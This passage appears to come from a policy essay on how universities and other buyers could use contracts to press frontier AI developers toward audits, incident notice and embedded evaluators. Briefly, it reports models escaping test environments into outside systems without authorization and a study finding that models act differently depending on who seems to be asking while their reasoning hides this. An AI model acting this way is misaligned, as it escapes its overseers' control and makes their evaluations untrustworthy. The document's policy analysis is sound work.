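SURF did this without a binding pledge. Its assessments are advice, and each institution decides for itself. But SURF treats all suppliers alike and always publishes its findings, and members take them seriously. Radboud University, for example, cited SURF's advice to explain why it did not offer the full version of Copilot. A trusted body whose advice most members follow may put nearly as much pressure on a supplier as a formal boycott, and universities would find it much easier to join.

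The Dutch institutions have also been building an alternative. EduGenAI, developed for SURF and a national education program, gives students and staff access to several generative AI tools under better privacy terms. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* (2025) also found 12 risks in this service and advised on how to prevent them during development. A service like this gives universities another option when they negotiate with Microsoft. It would help less in negotiations with a frontier developer if its best models came from the same few companies.

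## Which safety conditions could buyers write into a contract and check?

The two best conditions to write into a contract are a yearly external audit with a summary for customers, and prompt notice of serious incidents. A buyer can define both fairly precisely, and a developer can accept them without waiting for its rivals to do the same. A published safety framework is even easier to check, but state law already requires one, so asking for it changes little. Customers are least able to check the conditions that would reduce severe risks the most, such as limits on models that a developer uses only in-house.

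### Seven conditions and five questions

A buyer would want to know five things about each condition. Is it specific enough that two readers would agree on whether the developer had met it? Can the buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, check whether the developer has met it? Can one developer meet it alone? Does it concern the product being bought, as purchasing law often requires? And what would the developer have to give up to meet it?

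The burden on the developer matters because, as Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project warned, an AI company may fear falling behind its rivals more than it fears any campaign. An audit takes fees and staff time, which a developer can estimate in advance, while a developer that promises to slow down could lose its place in the market.

| Condition | Specific? | Can the buyer verify it? | Can one developer meet it alone? | Does it concern the product? | Cost to the developer |
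|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Its existence is, its strictness isn't | Can read it, can't see whether the developer follows it | Yes | Partly | Very low, since the law requires it |
| External audit with a summary for customers | Yes, if the clause fixes the scope, depth and date | Through the auditor | Yes | Partly | Moderate |
| Prompt notice of serious incidents | Yes, if the clause defines an incident | Only if a hidden incident comes out | Yes | Yes, for models the developer sells | Little money, possible embarrassment |
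| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Can read the policy, may hear of retaliation | Yes | Barely | Low |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Fairly | Through the evaluators | Yes | Partly | High |
| Limits on models used only internally | Possible, but difficult | Only through an auditor or evaluator | Yes, at the risk of falling behind | No | Possibly very high |
| Commitment to slow or pause development | Rarely | Only through people inside the company | Rarely | No | Very high, unless rivals do the same |

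### What developers must already publish

California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. New York will follow in January 2027 and Illinois a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

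The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover, including the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous and what the developer does to reduce the danger. But the developer sets the thresholds itself, so a lax framework could comply.

A contract that simply demands "a robust safety framework" would have the same weakness. Johnston's first warning was that vague demands invite vague promises.

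The three state laws are so similar that they amount to a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Buyers everywhere can therefore read these disclosures for free. The main weakness is that developers write them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that the California and New York laws, along with parts of the EU's AI Act, generally have developers assess their own risks and report on how they manage them. A buyer that only wants to know whether a framework exists could ask on a form like the GovAI FactSheet.

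Buyers still have some reason to repeat a legal duty in a contract. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so a customer cannot sue under it, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A contract can give the customer a remedy, such as the right to leave early. The clause might also outlast the law, which Illinois enacted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, which objects to any state law regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

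### Incidents, and the people who know about them

A notice clause would give customers information that the state laws do not. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and California gives them 15 days. The Illinois definition is narrow. The theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely.

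Many of the 2026 incidents might fall outside that definition. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. The Illinois deadline would apply to cases like these only if somebody was hurt or a model had deceived its developer.

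Customers would not see the reports, because Illinois exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, starting by January 2029. A university could ask the developer to tell it within 72 hours whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission or evades the developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. The developer could meet this condition by sending one email to all its customers.

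A university cannot detect an incident that the developer keeps quiet about, so it would depend on the hacked organization or an employee to speak up. This is the best argument for combining the notice clause with whistleblower protection, which otherwise seems unrelated to buying AI. Illinois will forbid retaliation against employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must set up an anonymous way to report problems internally. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of these incidents. A contract could ask the developer to protect all its staff and contractors in the same way. The buyer can read the resulting policy, and an employee who loses a job for speaking up can at least tell someone, as the Russell workers in Honduras did.

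Buyers would also have to react sensibly to the notices they get. Johnston's second warning, in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, is that campaigns can easily reward companies for looking better instead of being better. One campaign against developers' safety frameworks, for example, ran advertisements quoting AI leaders who had admitted that things could go catastrophically wrong. Johnston thought this might teach executives to stop talking about the danger and companies to stop publishing imperfect frameworks.

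Others in the discussion disagreed. One thought the public had every right to be outraged at people who build something they consider so dangerous. Another doubted there could be too much pressure, and suggested that one group attack the companies while another praised them. Johnston was happy for groups to use different tactics but objected to attacking a partial improvement. Switching to cage-free eggs cut the hens' hours of suffering by nearly half, but in Johnston's experience, activists who called the eggs a scam only strengthened the myth that the reform was meaningless. The second critic came to agree with Johnston.

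This is only one campaigner's experience, but the reasoning is strong for incident notices. If universities cancel a contract whenever they receive one, the developer that reports incidents most honestly will lose the most customers. Under a better clause, the buyer could cancel if the developer concealed an incident, but would respond to a reported incident by asking what the developer has changed.

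### Auditors that developers have already promised to hire

Buyers may not have to persuade developers to hire an auditor. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI). The two-page document describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

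The accord set no dates, but on December 3 the White House announced some. The companies agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, since the White House said only that each company "will aim to" have it meet by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

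The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

People in the auditing business have complained that the accord lacks rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Another auditor's commentary for Federal News Network, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), warns that firms that audit properly need protection from being undercut by firms that don't. Both critics sell audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but they are right that a company free to choose any auditor can choose an undemanding one.

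The accord helps a buyer coalition mainly by making its first request very small. The external auditors report to the company's own board, so customers would have to ask for the results. Ten universities could ask each developer for a summary of its accord auditor's findings. The developer has already promised the audit to the president, so it can't easily call audits impractical.

Illinois sets firmer rules for the audits it requires from January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. This addresses the problem in the Russell case, where two monitors could look at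 the same closure and answer different questions about it.

One weakness of these audits is that a developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, though it has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can. It may also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes freely. Another weakness is the supply of auditors. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack experience of formal audits.

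The Illinois law also changes what a buyer should ask for. If the ten universities renew in the second half of 2027, their new contracts will run mostly under that law, so a clause that only requires a yearly audit will add nothing after the first few months. To add more, the clause would have to require an earlier first audit, a deeper audit, or a better summary for customers than the public gets.

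### How deep an audit should go

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), defines four "AI Assurance Levels" that buyers can use to specify how thorough an audit must be. At each higher level, the auditor can be more confident in the conclusion.

A level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks and examines one AI system. The auditor tests several versions of the model through the same kind of connection that customers' software uses, and sees limited private information about the system and the decisions behind it. A level 2 audit takes months or longer and also examines the company. The auditor gets partial access to the inner workings of key systems and can test those systems with their safeguards removed. The auditor also reads unredacted safety documents, training logs and records of how the company allocates its computing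 power, and interviews staff in several departments.

Level 1 would give a university some information about the product it is buying, but only level 2 could provide much evidence of whether the developer keeps its promises. The levels are only a proposal. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that nobody had yet set a standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

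### A sample clause, and how to get around it

A first attempt at an audit clause might read like this:

> Once a year, an independent auditor will check whether the developer has followed its published safety framework. The developer will send the customer a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report.

This is already more precise than most of what campaigners have asked for. But suppose a developer does as little as it can to satisfy it. In March it rewrites its framework so that a bad test result leads only to an internal review, where before it would have delayed a release. It hires a consultancy that hopes to sell it other services. The consultants spend two weeks on the model universities use and find that the developer followed the new framework. They don't ask about a stronger model the developer's engineers have been using since January. The customers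 get one paragraph saying that the developer complied in all important respects.

The developer has fully complied with the clause, but the universities have learned almost nothing about severe risks. If the consultants had found something bad, the developer could have asked them to keep the report in draft, and the 30-day period would never have started.

A tighter version would close most of these gaps:

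> By June 30 each year, an auditor with no other significant business with the developer will check whether the developer followed its safety framework for all its most capable models, including those it uses only in-house. The audit will meet at least AI Assurance Level 2, or a later standard approved by the certifier named in this contract. The auditor will write a summary for customers that lists every significant departure from the framework, every change that weakened it since the last audit, and any access the developer refused. The customer may end the contract without penalty if it does not receive the summary by July 31.

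The developer's lawyers would probably object to most of this, and each university would have to decide which parts it could give up. The fixed date and the requirement that the auditor write the summary seem most worth keeping, because they put little burden on the developer unless it has something to hide.

Even the tighter clause covers only whether the developer kept its promises, which may have been weak from the start. To find out whether they were, someone has to judge the framework itself, which few purchasing offices could do.

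### Could a certifier or a rating do the judging?

Johnston's answer to vague demands is a trusted certifier, which would spare a university from judging for itself which tests for biological weapons are best. Nobody fills that role for frontier AI yet, but some states have made a start. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws of 2026. One calls for a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for AI auditors, and the other creates a register of auditors and bans unregistered firms from doing AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. A contract starting in late 2027 might be able to require an auditor from California's register, if the register is running by then. Registration would presumably show that an auditor meets a minimum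 standard, which is less than Johnston had in mind.

The Transparency Coalition, which supports these laws, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they sign off on a company's books. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But Andersen's case also shows that the fear of ruin doesn't always stop an auditor from approving misleading accounts.

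A certifier would help less with Johnston's second worry, because a developer can prepare for a test it knows is coming, and a model can, in a sense, do the same. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be talking to them, and that they tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. The differences were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

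Ratings are cheaper to use than audits. Royall suggested the Foundation Model Transparency Index but thinks very few public servants have the training to apply it. The index measures openness rather than the quality of safeguards, so a developer could score well by describing poor safeguards in great detail.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is closer to what campaigners care about, because a panel of experts grades developers on safety itself. However, the panel relies largely on public information and on what the companies choose to tell it. The institute also campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so a developer could easily call the grades biased. Buyers could still use a rating like this to award some of the points in a tender, but it would be a poor basis for a cancellation clause, since a developer's grade can fall just because the graders changed their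 method.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Outside evaluators working inside a developer could see far more than an auditor who checks once a year. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow its progress and proposed embedding evaluators in frontier companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings.

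Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators whom the developers don't own and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. They said each company should have several evaluation groups with different expertise and let them disagree in public. The evaluators should be free to publish, apart from temporary redactions for reasons such as security and privacy, and safe from lawsuits or loss of funding if the company dislikes the results. They should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work. The forum also has a standard, AEF-1, which some evaluators have begun to use.

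These conditions are specific enough that a buyer could copy them into a contract almost word for word, but it is less certain that the arrangement would work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless as none. But he also thinks evaluators who go for Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticize them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

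Both also distrust the redactions. Amodei said Anthropic could remove sensitive, privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. Edwards expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial.

Several frontier companies have publicly called for embedded evaluators, which the open letter welcomed. A university could ask those companies to put their public statements in a contract. It is unlikely to get evaluators into a company that doesn't want them, but a refusal would at least show that the company's public offer wasn't firm.

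### Models that no customer uses

When a university buys a chatbot, the sale doesn't cover models that the developer uses only in-house, and the developer can say that they don't concern the customer. But one of those models could be the company's most dangerous, because it may be more capable than the chatbot and may have access to the company's own systems.

The state laws leave part of the same gap open. In Illinois, a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a new frontier model, which means making it available to someone outside the company. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

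The Illinois audit covers in-house models. The framework must explain how the developer manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that one evades human oversight, and the auditor checks compliance with the framework rules as a whole. It is hard to predict how much of this customers will see after the redactions, so a buyer coalition could ask for one sentence in the auditor's summary saying whether the developer followed its framework for models it uses only in-house. This would reveal no trade secrets, and a refusal to include it would be informative.

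An actual limit on these models is much harder to get. Buyers might ask a developer to finish testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before letting its engineers use the model widely. The rule is fairly clear, and the Illinois law already calls for frameworks to describe a review before extensive internal use. But a customer could confirm compliance only through an auditor or an embedded evaluator, and every week of testing would delay the developer's own work.

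### Slowing down or stopping

A commitment to slow or pause fails nearly every test in the table. Buyers would have to define what counts as slower, and the developer would fall behind any rival that hadn't made the same promise. The exception is the conditional pledge that protesters demanded in 2026, in which a chief executive promises to pause if all the others do. One developer can make that promise alone, and anyone can check whether it has. The developer also gives up little by making it, mainly because the condition may never be met.

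PauseAI and others who want a halt may find all of this too weak, and they have a serious argument. An auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own rules, and those rules allow it to keep building more powerful models. A developer that passes gets a certificate to show customers and politicians, while the danger that worries PauseAI keeps growing. Johnston's warning about looking safe therefore also applies to the buyers' own condition.

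The best reply is that a pause would need inspectors too, because no company will stop for long if it suspects that its rivals are training in secret. A level 2 audit includes records of how the developer allocates its computing power, and a large training run ought to show up in them. Buyers who pay for audits in 2027 would help more people learn to read such records. Someone who expects the next model or two to be catastrophic could reasonably answer that there isn't time for this.

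## Could these buyers change what an AI developer does?

Institutional buyers could probably get an AI developer to accept a condition that is easy to meet, such as giving customers a summary of an audit, but they would be very unlikely to make it delay a new model, because they don't spend enough. California State University's contract, one of the largest in higher education, brings OpenAI about as much in a year as the company earns in a little over two hours. Universities and cities would have to rely more on how a public refusal to buy affects a developer's reputation and staff. Large employers spend far more, and several dozen of them together could threaten more revenue than all US universities.

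### Johnston's rule

Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project came away from animal welfare campaigns convinced that a company's choice is mostly a matter of simple accounting. It gives in if it expects resisting the campaign to cost at least as much as complying:

> R ≥ C

R is the cost of resisting and C the cost of complying, both as the company estimates them. Johnston left it there, but it helps to split each side into parts:

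> R = p × L + H
>
> C = D + F + I − B

L is the profit on the sales that buyers threaten to withdraw, and p is the company's estimate of the chance that they will do so. H is all the other harm from refusing, such as bad publicity, unhappy staff or stricter laws. On the other side, D is the direct cost of complying, such as an auditor's fees, and F is the loss from falling behind rivals. I is the harm from further demands, which activists may make if they decide the company is an easy target. B is whatever the company gains by complying, such as good publicity.

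Johnston called the rule an oversimplification, since the people who run companies sometimes just want to do the right thing. But Johnston thought the rule explained most of the difference between the companies that gave in and those that didn't.

For a food company that switches to cage-free eggs, F is close to zero and D has a limit. The company pays perhaps 10–20% more for one ingredient. Johnston worried that for an AI company, F might have no clear upper limit. Google had more than 90% of the web search market in 2023, yet when Microsoft put a chatbot into its much smaller search engine, Google treated it as an emergency. If a company believes a short delay could lose it the most valuable market in history, no customer can threaten it with a comparable loss.

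This is a strong argument against conditions that slow a developer down, but it has little force against a condition such as emailing customers about an incident, which wouldn't put a developer behind its rivals. Anthropic seems to make a similar distinction. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's prospectus for its stock market listing accepts outside evaluators inside the company whether or not its rivals do, but the company will slow development only if the whole industry does. Its business plan depends on using AI to speed up AI research, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Anthropic will therefore see any condition that affects this work as very damaging to its business.

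### What each condition would take

If we set aside H, I and B for now, the buyers need contracts worth at least the cost of complying, divided by both p and the share of the price that is profit. That share is high. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so it kept about 85 cents of each dollar before research and other costs.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a one in four chance that the buyers will leave. The costs in this table are invented, and the cost of delay assumes that waiting a month sends 2% of a $50 billion company's business to its rivals for a year.

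| Condition | Cost to the developer | Contracts the buyers need, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents | $100,000 | about $0.5 million |
| Deep external audit | $5 million | about $24 million |
| One month's delay of a new model | $1 billion | about $4.7 billion |

One of the ten hypothetical universities, paying $500,000 a year, could get the incident notice on its own. Getting the audit would take about two contracts the size of California State's, and getting the delay would take more than 360 of them.

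The buyers can improve these odds by making their threat more believable. If a public pledge raised p from one in four to three in four, they would need only about $8 million of contracts for the audit, but still about $1.6 billion for the delay. The audit may also cost less than assumed in the table, since the leading developers have already promised the White House that they will hire auditors. They would then only have to write a summary for customers and bear any embarrassment it causes.

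### How many universities make 1%?

California State pays OpenAI $13 million a year, and the University of California pays it $1.2 million. The next table shows how many contracts of each size would equal 1% of a developer's yearly revenue. The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and, for the third quarter, from Mowshowitz. The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

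| Revenue, scaled to a full year | 1% of it | California State contracts | University of California contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026: $32.6 billion | $326 million | 25 | 272 |
| Anthropic, third quarter: $67.2 billion | $672 million | 52 | 560 |
| OpenAI, third quarter: $40 billion | $400 million | 31 | 333 |
| OpenAI, pace in late November: $50 billion | $500 million | 38 | 417 |

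The two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic counts all the sales that its cloud partners make for it, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. This doesn't matter much here, because the universities' share is tiny either way.

The US doesn't have 38 university systems the size of California State. It has roughly 19 million college students. If a single coalition bought ChatGPT for all of them at California State's price of about $24 per student, it would pay OpenAI some $460 million a year, or 0.9% of the company's revenue. American higher education could threaten to withdraw at most about that much in such subscriptions, and only if every college in the country joined.

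Delay also reduces the buyers' leverage. The number of contracts needed to equal 1% of Anthropic's revenue doubled between the first half of the year and the third quarter. If a coalition takes two years to organize, its members may matter less to the developer by then than they did at the start.

Total public-sector spending is unclear. One of Anthropic's biggest known public-sector contracts was a $200 million deal with the Pentagon. If the Pentagon had spent it all in one year, it would have made up only 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the company's third-quarter rate.

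### Employers have more to withdraw

Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They paid an average of about $2.2 billion a year each, as much as 170 contracts the size of California State's. If one of the five left, Anthropic would lose about 5% of its revenue, more than five times what OpenAI would lose if the imaginary national coalition of colleges left.

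Many other large customers rank below these five. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million. Even if each of the 250 paid only $10 million, 67 of them would make up 1% of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Rijo (2026) adds in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that more than 11,900 customers, mostly organizations, each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year.

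So the arithmetic favors a campaign aimed at employers, though the very largest customers are probably poor candidates. Some of them presumably sell software built on Claude and would damage their own products by leaving. An ordinary company that uses Claude for accounting or programming could switch more easily. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, but Fried reports that they spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. They could therefore afford to pay a bit more for a supplier that accepts an audit. But with so little money involved, nobody senior enough to care about safety conditions may ever look at the purchase.

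Many of these customers can leave quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let the customer cut its usage or quit with little or no notice. The company has been offering lower prices to customers who make multi-year commitments to a minimum amount. A customer that accepts loses most of its leverage until the term ends, so the best time to ask for a safety clause is just before signing, when Anthropic wants the commitment.

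Buyers could also press an AI developer indirectly, through the companies that sell its models. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A university may spend little on AI but a great deal on email, storage and office software from Microsoft or Google, and it could raise its safety condition when it renews that larger contract. Jamie Harris found some evidence that a boycott works better against everything a company sells than against one type of product. But leaving Microsoft altogether would be so disruptive that the company might not believe a university's threat to do so.

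### Do lost sales hurt when chips are scarce?

Everything so far assumes that a developer loses money when a customer leaves. It may lose very little if it is short of computing capacity and has other customers waiting. Suppose a university that pays $500,000 a year leaves, and a bank takes over the same capacity for $480,000. The developer loses only $20,000 a year. It might even make more money than before, because universities pay low prices. If nobody is waiting, the chips sit idle and the developer loses nearly the full $500,000, since it has to pay for the chips anyway.

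In spring 2026 Anthropic was probably closer to the first situation, as its revenue more than doubled in a single quarter. The evidence from the autumn is mixed. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's growth slowed to about 47% in the third quarter and that OpenAI won back ground partly through "aggressive price cuts". A company that can't serve all its customers has little reason to cut prices. EconoTimes, which doesn't name its source, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

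Anthropic has also committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and Kahn notes that it must pay for much of this even if its customers use little computing. It told investors that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet these commitments. Losing customers should matter more to a developer in this position than to one with a waiting list. Both companies, especially OpenAI, probably want every sale more than they did in the spring.

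But a developer could use the chips freed by a boycott to train or test its next model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing to develop future models, four times what it spent on serving customers. A boycott by a few universities would free only a trivial amount of capacity, but campaigners who want to slow AI development can't assume that fewer sales would mean less training.

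### Reputation, staff and habits

Since the money is small, universities and cities would have to rely mostly on H. Employees may be the most promising part of it. Anthropic warned investors that many of its staff joined because of its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they come to feel it isn't living up to those values. Anthropic earns $6.6 million a year per employee, according to Fried. Losing one engineer doesn't cost a company that much, but the figure gives a sense of scale. If a public refusal by a hundred universities made two or three respected researchers leave, that might matter more to Anthropic than losing a contract like California State's.

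Universities are unusually well placed to influence AI developers because they train the people developers want to hire. If a computer science department announced that its university had dropped a supplier for refusing an audit, the department's former students would read the statement closely. Few of the developer's staff would probably oppose an audit, because most would see it as something the company has already agreed to.

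QuitGPT grew because people were angry about war and surveillance. A refusal to change an audit clause is duller, so the wider public might pay less attention to it.

Universities also supply future customers. OpenAI charges California State about a tenth of what an individual subscriber pays, possibly because students who learn on ChatGPT may keep using it at work. If one in twenty of California State's 470,000 students later subscribed at $240 a year because of the university's contract, OpenAI would receive another $5.6 million a year, nearly half the value of the contract. More students enroll every year, so the total could grow. But many students already get ChatGPT on their own, so cancelling the contract would keep only some students from becoming customers. OpenAI also has more than 100 million paying users, and half its revenue now comes from businesses.

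### A stock listing and its paperwork

A company that sells shares to the public has to warn investors about anything that could seriously hurt its business. In principle, customers could reach investors through these warnings, because investors would notice if a developer had to report that a group of universities and cities refused to buy from it on safety grounds.

Anthropic's listing suggests that such a warning wouldn't deter many investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in a risk section of about 94 pages. Anthropic sold the shares at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Investors who read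 about the risk of human extinction and bought anyway would probably not be put off by a dispute with ten universities.

AI developers might take lost revenue more seriously than distant danger, and a large group of employers could threaten that revenue. The timing could also help, because OpenAI has delayed its own stock market listing until 2027 and will want to avoid public disputes in the months before it. The universities in the earlier example renew their contracts in the second half of 2027, so they would do well to make their request in the first half, while OpenAI is still preparing to list.

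Owning shares gives pension funds limited control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects the majority of the board. Outside shareholders can ask questions and sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance profit against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. Its directors could therefore accept a costly safety condition without failing in their duty to shareholders, but they don't have to accept one that a customer proposes.

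### A precedent for lawmakers

A developer that has accepted a clause in fifty contracts can't easily tell a legislature that the same rule is unworkable. This may be the best reason for campaigners to pursue small contracts. A clause that requires a developer to send an audit summary to ten universities might do little by itself, but a lawmaker could copy its wording into a bill that covers every developer.

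The developer can also foresee this and may refuse a harmless clause because of the precedent it could set, which makes I larger than the cost of the clause suggests. Whether a precedent helps or hurts the buyers depends on what the developer expects to happen anyway. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so a company gains little by resisting an audit in 2027 to keep audits from becoming the norm. It has much more reason to resist a limit on models that it uses only in-house, because such a limit might otherwise never become law.

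### A thousand advertisers against Facebook

The 2020 advertising boycott of Facebook is a good test of whether buyers can change what a company does, because over a thousand customers acted at once and Facebook published its revenue soon after. In June, civil rights groups including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP launched the campaign, called Stop Hate for Profit. They asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July and gave Facebook ten demands about hate speech and false information. Unilever, Coca-Cola and other large brands stopped advertising there.

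Facebook's shares fell about 8% on the day Unilever announced its decision, a loss of about $56 billion in market value, but they recovered within weeks.

The boycott had no clear effect on Facebook's revenue. Facebook had more than eight million advertisers, most of them small businesses that took no part. The research firm Pathmatics estimated that the hundred biggest advertisers supplied only about 6% of Facebook's advertising revenue in 2019. It also estimated that they spent about 12% less in July 2020 than in July 2019, partly because of the pandemic. Facebook's advertising revenue still grew about 10% in the first three weeks of July, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Its total revenue for July to September was $21.5 billion, up 22% from a year earlier.

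Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had expected this. According to a report in The Information at the time, he told employees that Facebook wouldn't change its policies over a threat to a small part of its revenue, and that the advertisers would soon be back. L in the inequality was small and the boycott had an end date, so Facebook had little reason to fear that the advertisers would stay away.

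Yet Facebook did make concessions. It agreed to outside audits of its advertising safeguards and of its figures on harmful content, and it created a senior civil rights job, which it filled in January 2021. In October 2020 it banned Holocaust denial, which the Anti-Defamation League had wanted for years. The boycott doesn't fully explain these changes, because Facebook also faced a critical civil rights audit that it had commissioned itself, a presidential election and considerable pressure from politicians. The organizers were disappointed after meeting Zuckerberg in July 2020, and complained that Facebook had not committed to most of their demands.

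This fits the distinction between cheap and expensive conditions fairly well. Facebook accepted audits and hired an executive, but kept the system that decides which posts people see and that earns nearly all its money. If a coalition of AI buyers asked for an audit summary, it would be requesting the kind of concession Facebook made.

The comparison with Facebook fits universities better than employers. A university matters about as little to OpenAI as a single brand did to Facebook, and it has no product as famous as Coca-Cola to attract attention. Anthropic depends much more on its biggest customers than Facebook did, so a few large employers could do it more financial harm than a thousand advertisers did to Facebook. They would still have to be serious about it, because a company has good reason to wait out a boycott that everyone knows will end in a month.

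### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a single, very powerful buyer tried to get Anthropic to drop safety limits.

Anthropic signed its $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual rules for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a later court opinion.

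In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The designation also bars defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

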